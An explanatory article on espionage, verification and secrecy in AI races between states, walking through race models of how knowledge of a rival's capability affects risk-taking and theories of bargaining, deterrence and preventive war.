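# Espionage, Verification and Secrecy in AI Races Between States

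## What states try to keep secret about AI, and how rivals find out

In an AI race between states, governments try to develop more capable AI systems than their rivals, mostly through the companies on their territory. The main competitors are the United States and China. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in its 2026 threat assessment, called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States. Each side has reasons to hide what it has built and to find out what the other has built.

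Espionage is secretly gathering information about a rival's AI or stealing the technology. Verification is a set of agreed procedures that one party uses to check that another is following a rule. Both give a rival information, and researchers disagree about when that makes a race safer or worse.

Private companies hold most of these secrets, but foreign governments may not distinguish much between a company and its state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The writers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. To a rival that sees companies this way, a firm's secrets are state secrets, whether or not the firm has a government contract.

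### Four secrets

A state can hide the existence and size of an AI programme. Suppose a government fills an unmarked building with AI chips and trains a model there for its intelligence service. A rival that doesn't know about the building will underestimate the country's overall AI effort, however much it knows about the country's commercial products. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that covert data centres may be hard to detect, and that the problem grows as developers learn to spread one training run over many sites. The paper favours tracking the chips instead, because they come through a narrow supply chain.

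Rivals may also not know a developer's capability, meaning what its best system can do. A company might have a model that finds software flaws better than anything on sale and use it in-house for months without releasing it. Rivals who test the products on sale will then underestimate the company's capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this gap in a model of two competing developers by assuming that a rival observes internal capability only after a fixed delay, at deployment.

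States also try to keep secret how a system works, which covers its weights, algorithms and training data. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. Algorithmic secrets are the methods used in training. A thief who copies only these has no working model, but may later train a better one, or train an equal one more cheaply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such methods can let a developer build a powerful model with fewer resources, and that they are probably less well protected than weights. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that leading companies were already reluctant to publish even a model's architecture or the amount of computing power behind it, and that efficiency gains spread mainly through employees who changed jobs.

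Finally, states try to hide what they intend to do with AI. A state can use the same model, if it is good at breaking into computer networks, to test its own defences or to attack someone else's. US intelligence agencies judge intentions as well as capabilities. In an earlier edition of their annual assessment, reported in BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*, they said that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. No test of a Chinese model could confirm that goal. States also hide how they use AI. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes that they have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards of their diplomatic and intelligence work.

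Intentions also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Governments replace their personnel, and the same people may want different things once overwhelming power comes within reach. So even a state that knew a rival's present aims perfectly would know little about what the rival will want in five years, and an honest government cannot guarantee its successor's intentions.

A state can lose one of these secrets and keep the rest. A satellite photograph of a new data centre reveals that a large facility exists, but almost nothing about what runs inside it. Anyone can measure the capabilities of a publicly released model while its training methods stay hidden. A rival that steals a training method still doesn't know how strong the owner's best model is, because that also depends on how much computing power the owner has devoted to it. But a rival that steals a model's weights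 also learns that model's capabilities, because it can run and test the model, though it doesn't learn those of any successor already in training.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is an essay on what Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project may teach about AI. In the discussion beneath it, the author makes a similar distinction between hiding a project's existence and hiding its techniques. The Manhattan Project did both, but in an AI race the techniques could be secret while everyone knows which projects exist and roughly how good they are.

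### The two effects of espionage

Espionage can show a state how advanced its rival's AI is. It may also transfer technology, which narrows the gap between them. Much confusion comes from treating these two effects as one.

An agent who photographs a slide of internal test scores gives their government a better idea of where it stands, but both countries' systems remain exactly as capable as before. Copying the weights gives the thief's government the rival's model itself. The two kinds of espionage may well have opposite effects on caution. A government that learns it is far ahead might slow down and take more care, while a theft that closes the gap removes the room to do so.

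Leaders and laggards also spy for different reasons. The essay on nuclear espionage observes that spying can help a laggard catch up, but it is hard to see how it extends a leader's lead unless the leader is behind in some area. A leader that spies is therefore mostly after information, though its motives may still be unfriendly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a sequence in which intelligence agencies first obtain the details of a rival's AI projects, then use them to choose targets for covert sabotage.

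Simple, abstract ideas are the easiest to steal, and the essay argues that their theft matters most if AI advances through a few key insights. If it advances mainly through scale, a stolen idea is worth less to a country that lacks the chips. Some of a leading laboratory's knowledge is also tacit, such as its researchers' sense of which directions are worth trying, and a spy can't copy that from a server. Model weights are less subject to these limits, and nuclear history offers no close equivalent. A country that stole a bomb design still needed plutonium and years of engineering, but a thief can run a copied model without understanding why it works.

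The essay argues that espionage also makes rivals more hostile. One reader objected that even allies spy on each other when the stakes are high, so governments' anger at finding a spy is largely ritual. The author partly agreed, conceding that governments assume somebody is spying on them and hardly react to the spies they have already allowed for, but still expects real damage from an unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive post. The author's view seems better, though neither side offered more than a few historical impressions.

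### What each side knows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a formal model of an AI race between development teams, defined three conditions according to who knows what about capability. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applied these conditions to two states. In both models, each competitor's capability is a random value between zero and a known maximum, with every value equally likely.

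Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 10 and a state's own capability is 7. Under *no information*, the state knows only that its capability and its rival's both lie within that range. Under *private information*, it knows its own 7 but not its rival's number, so it can only infer a 70% chance that the rival's is lower. Under *public information*, both sides know both numbers, so the state can tell whether the race is close, with its rival at 6.8, or whether it has a wide lead, with its rival at 2.

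The "no information" condition assumes that a state doesn't know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues reasoned in 2013 that research groups know how much money and talent they have but not how hard the problem is, so they can't tell how close they are to solving it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the condition as a lower bound, because real states are likely to have at least some understanding of how to build the technology.

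These conditions vary only one of the four secrets. In the basic models, everybody knows that the rival exists and how much each side would mind losing, and nobody can steal anything. Public information is therefore equivalent to full disclosure, or to perfect espionage that informs both sides but transfers nothing. The race models are used to work out how much risk competitors take under each condition, and more knowledge is better in some cases and worse in others.

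Real intelligence matches none of these three cases. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that a refined model could make information about capability "uncertain and fuzzy", and it is fuzzy even when nobody is hiding anything. The post *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, to compare models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones. The open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. The gap has probably changed since, but the result still matters to intelligence analysts because the choice of test alone roughly doubled the estimate, even though anyone could examine the open models.

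A rival may also plant false data. Soviet intelligence received the American plutonium bomb design from two separate spies, which made it less likely that the design was an FBI trick. False beliefs about a rival can drive a race by themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark, printed in *Newsweek* in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

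Intelligence also arrives late. In the model with a deployment delay, a longer delay lets a developer build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes a secret sprint more tempting. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the reverse case, in which one side stops and the other learns of it only after a random interval. If the news travels slowly enough, both sides may keep racing forever. Both papers are about firms and suggest only that their results might extend to the United States and China.

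Knowledge gained through espionage is often one-sided. A state with an agent inside a rival's laboratory knows both states' capabilities, while the rival knows only its own and continues to act as though its secret were safe. Even if both states had such an agent, their capabilities would not quite be public information in the models' sense, because neither state could be sure what the other knew.

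### Ways of finding out

Human sources are people inside a project, or who recently left it, who pass on documents or explain what the documents leave out. Intrusion means breaking into a network to read or copy its contents, such as test results or model weights. Remote sensing means observing from a distance, by satellite or by intercepting signals, and governments are no longer the only ones who do it. Amy Zegart, in Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, counts commercial satellites, technology companies and armchair researchers among today's sources of sophisticated intelligence. Trade data, above all on AI chips, help an analyst estimate how much computing power a country could have. Anyone with an account can test a released product and can also train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation that gives the new model some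 of the original's abilities. In an agreed inspection, the host lets foreign inspectors into a data centre to count chips or install cameras.

Satellites and trade data mostly show whether a programme exists and how large it is, while products mostly show the capability of what the owner has chosen to release. To learn about unreleased models or methods, a rival needs human sources or intrusion, unless the owner agrees to show it something. Intentions are harder to discover by any of these means, though human sources are probably the best. Scher and Thiergart also rate interviews and whistleblower programmes highly for agreed verification, because they can help check many kinds of claim.

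### How checking a rival could restore privacy

A commenter on the essay on nuclear espionage questioned its author's suggestion that capability levels might be open while techniques stayed secret, asking how anyone would arrange honest and credible disclosure. Verification is the usual answer, but it involves a transparency-security trade-off, because an inspection strong enough to catch cheating may also expose what the inspected state must protect, such as its training methods.

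Some of those who worry that knowledge of a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous want to restore private information. They would let a rival learn whether a state is keeping a rule, but little else about its capability. Verification reveals information, so it is not obvious how it could leave a rival knowing less.

Without inspection, a state seldom keeps all its secrets. More often, a rival cannot tell whether the state is following the rules and therefore spies on everything. An agreement might improve on this in three ways.

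A state can try to reduce spying by disclosing selected facts, so that its rival has less reason to steal the others. It might, for instance, declare its AI chips and fit them with a mechanism that proves roughly where they are by timing their replies to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart point out that such a mechanism could reveal a chip's general location and nothing more. The state gives up some secrecy about the size of its programme to protect its capabilities and methods. However, the rival may keep spying anyway, and the disclosure may help it more than the state intended. In August 1945, the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, partly to set limits on what people could discuss. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

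Another approach is for a state to prove only that it is complying. If the rule forbids training runs above a certain size, the inspector needs to know whether such a run took place, not what the resulting models can do. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check this, including re-running samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. A simpler method is to throttle the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still answer users' questions but cannot join a large training run. This requires physical access and monitoring, but inspectors don't need to see the code. Writing in November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they surveyed to need years of development, and they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Even a bare "pass" reveals some information, because a rival learns that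 no run exceeded the limit, which puts a loose ceiling on capability. A pass under a rule that limited capability directly would reveal more.

States could also agree not to spy, which would restore private information most directly if they kept the agreement. But successful espionage is secret, so each side would have to rely on its own counterintelligence to detect cheating, and a side that complied would lose one of its means of checking the other's promises. A narrower agreement might be easier to accept. Two governments could promise not to steal model weights but continue to count each other's data centres by satellite, which would limit the transfer of technology while preserving much of their ability to monitor each other.

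## How knowing a rival's capability changes risk-taking in race models

The case for restoring private information relies on a result that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013. In their model, an AI race can become more dangerous when competitors learn more about each other's capability, or even about their own. This is an information hazard, meaning knowledge that does harm simply because people have it. If the result carries over to states, espionage can make a race more dangerous even when the spy steals no technology. Ten years later, Emery-Xu and colleagues rebuilt the model with an element of chance and found that openness is often safer. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about how reliably a small lead wins the race.

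### A race without luck

In the two-team version of the 2013 model, each team has a random capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the higher score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's s, because the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

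A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If its rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters relative to dropping precautions. When μ is 4, a team that drops all precautions gains as much as it would from moving up a quarter of the capability range. When μ is 0.5, it gains more than any possible difference in capability could give it.

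Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the pair of choices where neither team could do better by changing only its own precautions. They suggest that real teams might reach it in stages, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other.

With no information, both teams face the same problem, so they choose the same level of precautions, s, and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its precautions by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(2e). The disaster risk is therefore 1 − μ/(2e), or zero once μ reaches 2e.

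Under private information, a team can match its precautions to its own capability. The stronger team always wins in equilibrium, so a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ. The same trade-off now gives s = x/(1 + e), up to the maximum of 1. A weak team takes more risk because it seldom wins, and extra risk does it no harm in the races it loses. The overall disaster risk, averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) when μ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) when μ is above it.

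Under public information, both teams can see the gap between them. The laggard can win only by undercutting the leader's precautions by more than the gap. If the leader chooses s, the laggard can win with precautions of at most s − gap, which is also the most that winning can be worth to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to undercut the leader if winning is worth no more to it than losing, so the leader can set s as high as gap/e, again up to 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(3e) when μ is below e, and (3eμ − e²)/(3μ²) otherwise.

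The formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Total ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. It isn't much of a policy option, though, because a government knows how good its own AI is. For espionage, the relevant comparison is between private and public information, and which of these is safer depends on enmity and μ. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, removing secrecy raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.42. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, it lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42.

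### Close rivals and weak winners

Under private information, where each team knows only its own capability, a strong team takes care however strong its rival is, so the winner takes risks only when both teams are weak. Under public information, where each team also knows its rival's capability, the danger comes from the teams being nearly equal, however strong they are. For example, suppose the teams have capabilities of 3.9 and 3.8 and an enmity of 1. Under private information, the leader takes every precaution and the risk is zero, but under public information, the leader's precautions fall to 0.1 and the risk rises to 0.9.

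Armstrong and colleagues use this difference to explain why public information is worse when μ is large. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ², while the chance that the two teams are close in capability falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

The two safety rules explain why the order reverses at lower values. Call the leader's capability x, the laggard's y and the enmity e. The leader's precautions are x/(1 + e) if it can't see its rival's capability and (x − y)/e if both sides can see each other's. As long as x is below 1 + e, disclosure therefore makes the leader less careful whenever y is more than x/(1 + e). That means more than half the leader's capability at an enmity of 1, and more than two thirds at 0.5.

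At maximum enmity this happens in half of such races, and in the other half disclosure makes the leader more careful. These effects would cancel out if safety had no ceiling, but a leader that is 1 point ahead already takes every precaution, so a lead of 1.8 makes it no more careful. When μ is 1, no lead can exceed 1, and the risk is 0.67 with or without disclosure. Below maximum enmity, a leader needs a smaller lead to be secure, which favors disclosure. The ceiling cancels this advantage only when μ is large enough, at about 1.67 for an enmity of 0.5.

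Secrecy looks even better with more competitors. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 0.10 to 0.22, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. Under private information, the risk falls from 0.013 to 0.005, because the best of five teams is seldom weak. When capability matters less, however, extra teams raise the risk under private information too.

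### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, a team with any lead, however small, wins for certain, so close rivals can gain a great deal from a tiny cut in safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use a logistic contest function, in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with a team's lead in performance. Performance is again capability minus safety. A state with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the race's decisiveness.

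At m = 0 the winner is random. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and at m = 20 it gives 88%. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Luck weakens the race to the bottom between two equally capable states. Without it, they drop all their precautions. When the outcome depends largely on chance, cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning too little to justify the danger. In the logistic model, the states' equilibrium level of precautions is 2/(em), capped at 1, where e is enmity and m is higher when luck matters less. With an enmity of 0.9, that level is 1 (complete safety) at m = 2, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20.

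Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that under no information and private information, risk always rises with decisiveness unless risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when luck plays no part than when luck decides everything. No information is always at least as safe as private information. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private information is more dangerous than public information below m = 6 and less dangerous above it.

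The switch happens because adding luck reduces risk-taking faster under public information. Most of the risk there comes from near-ties, where even a little luck weakens the reward for recklessness. Under private information the winner is usually further ahead, so the same amount of luck changes the odds less, and both states change their behaviour slowly as luck increases.

The threshold of 6 applies only to those settings. A label in Emery-Xu and colleagues' preprint also marks the 2013 model's private and public risks as equal at this point, and the formulas give about 0.495 for both. Public information is therefore more dangerous there when luck is small, but not when there is no luck.

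The article's formula for a race without luck contains a mistake. Both the preprint and the journal version state that public information is riskier when μ exceeds ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e), but the 2013 formulas lead to a square instead of the cube. With the cube, public information at an enmity of 1 would be riskier only when μ exceeds 3, but it is already riskier when μ is 2. At an enmity of 0.9, the cube would put the switch at a μ of 2.84, while the preprint's figure marks it at 1.44. Even the squared version is correct only for an enmity below about 0.62. At higher enmity, the switch comes at a smaller μ than the squared version gives. The mistake doesn't seem to affect the simulations.

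Emery-Xu and colleagues count perfect espionage as a case of public information. In their model, a race in which rivals can see each other's capabilities is safer than one under secrecy, unless small leads are close to decisive.

It is hard to say whether AI races meet that exception. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, but they expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the US and British governments had a much clearer idea of what the work would take, and so of what extra effort would achieve. Developers who improve AI models by adding computing power along a familiar trend seem closer to the situation in 1942. The 2023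 article treated human-level AI as probably decades away, so its optimism about openness in early, uncertain research may not fit the present race.

The article's historical evidence doesn't settle the matter. It consists of four cases, including the missile gap and Sputnik, each chosen to fit one combination of information and gap, so it can illustrate the mechanism but hardly test it. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also point out that leading AI laboratories published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. That argument is weaker now that companies are more reluctant to publish. In the same summary, they sensibly warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

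*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar logistic curve to model when two countries would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a race, and argues that self-interest could lead them to one. Its term for technological uncertainty works like the inverse of decisiveness, and its winner's advantage corresponds to enmity. But its equations take the capability gap as given, so the model can't show what happens when the countries misjudge it.

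### Seeing a rival's system and stealing it

All of these results concern knowledge alone. Theft also changes the gap, and the leader's safety rule makes it possible to separate the two effects. Suppose that enmity is 1, μ is 2, and the leader's capability is 1.6 against the laggard's 1.0. The laggard then steals enough technology to reach 1.3. The disaster risks are:

| | Before the theft (gap 0.6) | After the theft (gap 0.3) |
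|---|---|---|
| Each side knows only its own capability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both sides know both capabilities | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In this example, knowing the capability gap doubles the risk from 0.2 to 0.4 even without the theft, because the laggard has more than half the leader's capability. If both sides know the gap, the theft raises the risk further, to 0.7. If neither side knows it, the theft changes nothing, because the leader doesn't know that its rival has come closer and the thief still loses. In practice a thief usually learns something about the rival too, so the case where neither side knows the gap is mostly useful for comparison.

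An unnoticed theft can be as dangerous as a known one. If the leader still believes the gap is 0.6, it keeps its precautions at 0.6. The thief, now only 0.3 behind, can win with precautions just below 0.3. The risk is again about 0.7, but this time the thief builds the AI.

How much a theft raises the risk depends heavily on the starting gap and the level of enmity. With an enmity of 1, a theft that cuts a known gap from 1.2 to 0.9 raises the risk only from 0 to 0.1. With an enmity of 0.5, cutting the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the risk from 0 to 0.4.

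In a longer race, the laggard catching up might even reduce the risk to both states. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states whose technical knowledge grows by chance over many periods. In each period a state can wait, deploy a safer version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a more capable and more dangerous one. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much hope, the laggard holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys the risky technology while it is behind, and the shared risk falls once it catches up.

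This conflicts with the gap rule because the laggard's role differs between the two models. Under public information in the 2013 model, the laggard never wins, so it adds danger only by making the leader rush. In the longer race, the laggard can deploy a dangerous system itself. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is close enough to win, but only by cutting a corner.

Stolen safety methods could also raise the total risk in their model, because a modest improvement in the safety of a dangerous system may tempt a state to deploy it instead of a milder version. Past a certain point, further improvements always lower the risk, and this point comes sooner when enmity is high.

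A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that laggards are dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played competing companies that could develop their technology safely or unsafely. Games lasted about ten rounds on average, and whoever had taken the most development steps at the end won. Participants developed less safely when they fell behind. Both players saw the same information, so the game is closest to the public-information condition and can't show whether hiding the score would have helped. The participants were also playing as companies rather than states, and they faced no real disaster or enemy.

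### When only one side can see

The 2013 paper doesn't cover one-sided espionage, but its assumptions are enough to work out the effect. Suppose enmity is 1, μ is 2, and one state secretly learns its rival's capability y. The rival, suspecting nothing, keeps to the private-information rule, so it takes precautions of y/2 and ends up with a score of y/2. The spying state, whose own capability is x, can win with any precautions below x − y/2, so it chooses a level just under that, or complete safety if its lead is large enough.

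If the stronger state spies, it learns how careful it can be and still win, and the average disaster risk falls from 0.33 under private information to 0.17. If the weaker state spies, it often learns that it can beat its unsuspecting rival by being somewhat reckless, and the average risk rises to 0.50. If each state is equally likely to have the spy, the average risk stays at 0.33.

At these values, one-sided espionage is neither good nor bad on average, and its effect depends on which state spies. This fits poorly with both the view that more knowledge is dangerous and the view that it is reassuring. However, the calculation assumes the most extreme level of enmity and an unsuspecting target. A state that expected a spy would choose its precautions differently, and the laggard would lose some of its advantage.

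### Knowledge that lets rivals slow down together

In both race models, each side chooses only once. Neither can slow down in response to the other slowing down, so knowing a rival's capability cannot help them cooperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may have a different effect where agreements are possible.

Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of restraint between two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a steady pace. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. If this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the types they consider. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and if it is high, only restraint is.

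Under restraint, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Two level firms both pause if they aren't too far above the threshold. A known tie therefore leads to caution here, whereas it leads to the greatest danger in the 2013 model. The results differ because each firm here can respond if the other speeds up. This is also why hidden progress between deployments makes restraint harder to sustain.

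This result does not apply directly to hostile states. The firms in the model earn more when both advance by the same amount, and a disaster hurts them only by ending their profits. A government that sees its rival's progress as a threat in itself has less to gain from equal advances. Racing also remains a possible outcome at intermediate risk, so knowing a rival's capability makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

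Poor monitoring can keep both sides racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. Imperfect monitoring turns the game into a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps racing in the hope that its rival will stop.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also doubtful, because both states may test or deploy dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how much of overall safety depends on the loser. In their simulations, overall risk rises as the loser's share grows, whatever the states know about each other. Each state bears fewer of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care. Spying or disclosure that makes the leader more careful would then address only part of the risk.

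### Spying and disclosure as choices

The race models take what each state learns about its rivals as given, so no state decides whether to pay for a spy, deceive one or publish a result. Emery-Xu and colleagues call for models in which states make those choices. Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 review of AI race models describes none in which states choose how much to spy. Other branches of game theory have some of what such models would need.

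*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies two-player games in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's decisions before play begins. The spy in this model learns about the opponent's intentions rather than its capability. In equilibrium, the target has to allow for the chance that it is being watched, and a plan that the rival can see may work as a commitment. A state that wanted to slow down might therefore welcome a spy who would report that it had done so.

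The accuracy of the intelligence also matters. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model spying on a bomb programme, using an intelligence system whose known accuracy is better than chance but less than perfect. The AI race models don't include partly accurate intelligence of this kind.

Using stolen intelligence can also give the spy away. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) analyse a repeated game in which a spy can either hold back or act boldly on what it has heard and so reveal itself. Each time it holds back, the target becomes less suspicious and more willing to communicate truthfully, which makes bold action more tempting for a spy who is listening. In an AI race, this suggests that a laggard may sit on accurate information about the leader for a long time and then use it suddenly. The race would look like one with private information until shortly before the end.

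Bils and colleagues note that the target of espionage can respond by hiding or distorting information. Espionage could then leave the spying state less certain about its rival than the public-information condition assumes, or convinced of something false.

Economists who study innovation have given more attention to voluntary disclosure. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, consider two firms that can develop a product with an old method or first look for a faster one. When each firm can see whether the other has found the faster method, under some conditions the firm left behind abandons its own search and rushes ahead with the old method because it expects its rival to finish soon. When discoveries are private, a firm can't react this way, and it either continues its search or gradually moves some of its effort to the old method.

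In Kim and Poggi's model, a firm that finds a faster method can patent and license it or keep it secret. Firms conceal their discoveries when the prize for winning is very large and a rival has a good chance of overturning a patent by showing that it had already made the same discovery. When the stakes are moderate or patents are stronger, firms disclose and license. Rival states in an AI race would face very large stakes and could not count on licence fees from each other, and both of these favour concealment. However, the model leaves out the risk of a disaster that would harm all the competitors, and things that slow innovation in the model might make a dangerous technology safer.

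Information obtained by agreement also has a cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a technological leader and a follower under a verified pause, includes a cost of monitoring, whereas the earlier race models treat information as free.

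## How hidden capability affects attack, deterrence and arms control in theory and simulation games

In the race models, a state that falls behind can only cut its precautions or accept likely defeat. Real governments can also attack the leader's AI programme, threaten to attack it, or negotiate limits on what both sides build. Their choice depends partly on what they know about the rival's capability. Most of the theory comes from political scientists writing about conventional and nuclear weapons.

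### How hidden strength can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it.

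In a hypothetical example, two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. The first state makes an offer, and the second either accepts it or fights. The second state has a 50% chance of winning a war, or 80% if it has a secret AI system. Without the system, it expects 40 from a war (50 minus the 10 lost by fighting), so it accepts an offer of 40. With the system, it expects 70 and refuses anything less.

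The first state can offer 70, which guarantees peace and leaves it with 30. Or it can offer 40, which leaves it with 60 if its rival is weak but only 10 if its rival is strong and fights. The low offer has the higher expected payoff if the first state thinks the chance of a strong rival is below 60%. If the rival turns out to be strong, the two states fight, even though an offer of 70 would have left the first state better off and its rival no worse off.

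The strong state can't solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak state would make the same announcement to get the better offer. The strong state could demonstrate the system, but that might show its rival how to defend against it. An accurate spy would prevent this war, because the first state would know which offer to make.

Fearon also describes wars that better intelligence would not prevent. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now, even if both sides know exactly how strong the other is. If AI could give one state a sudden and overwhelming advantage, this commitment problem may be at least as serious as the information problem.

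AI also seems likely to make the information problem worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

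### Why states hide their strength anyway

Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori argue in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) that states themselves create the uncertainty that can lead to wars nobody wants. When states can arm in secret before bargaining, they have an incentive to keep their rivals uncertain about how well armed they are, even though this makes war possible.

The example above can be extended to show why. Suppose the second state starts out weak but can secretly spend 15 to become strong. If the first state always offers 40, the second does better by arming and fighting, which leaves it with 55. If the first state always offers 70, the second can accept without arming and keep the 15. But if the second state never arms, the first should go back to offering 40. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. The second state arms 60% of the time, the first offers 70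 half the time, and war occurs in 30% of cases.

If the first state could see whether its rival had armed, there would be no war. But the second state would arm every time, because doing so would always get it an offer of 70. Each state's average payoff would be the same as before. Openness would remove the risk of war but lead to more arming, which is a doubtful improvement if the weapon is an AI system that could itself cause a disaster.

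*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, describes the trade-off a state faces in deciding whether to reveal a secret capability. The capability can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that knows may develop a countermeasure. The state loses less by revealing it if the rival can do little in response, or if the state has another way of doing the same job.

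Whether a state gains by revealing an AI capability probably depends on how much it has to reveal to be believed. A demonstration of an AI system that finds software flaws is most convincing when it reveals a real flaw, but the rival can then fix that flaw. The owner keeps the system and may find other flaws, so one demonstration need not weaken its position much. Letting foreign experts test the system themselves would be more convincing but would also tell them more about its limits. Revealing the capability could also frighten a rival into attacking.

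### Attacking on uncertain evidence

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) explains how uncertainty about whether a rival is arming can lead to such an attack. If a state's arming is easy to see and its rival can credibly threaten to attack, the state has little reason to start arming, so there may be neither a weapon nor a war. If arming is hard to see, the state may try it in secret, and its rival may attack on a suspicion that is sometimes wrong. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US justified partly by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

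In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a weapons programme that takes time to succeed while a rival gets only imperfect signals of its progress. The rival can tolerate the programme as long as success seems far away, but has more reason to attack or seek a deal as success seems nearer. It may attack a programme that is still years from a weapon if it overestimates the programme's progress, or be surprised by the weapon if it underestimates it.

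An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem of false alarms could be. Suppose an intelligence agency believes there is a 20% chance that a rival is within months of a decisive AI system. It then notices that the rival's best researchers have stopped publishing. If this warning sign appears in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones, the chance of danger rises to 67%, and a government that attacked would be wrong one time in three. If the sign appears in 30% of harmless cases, the chance of danger rises only to 40%, and the government would be wrong three times in five.

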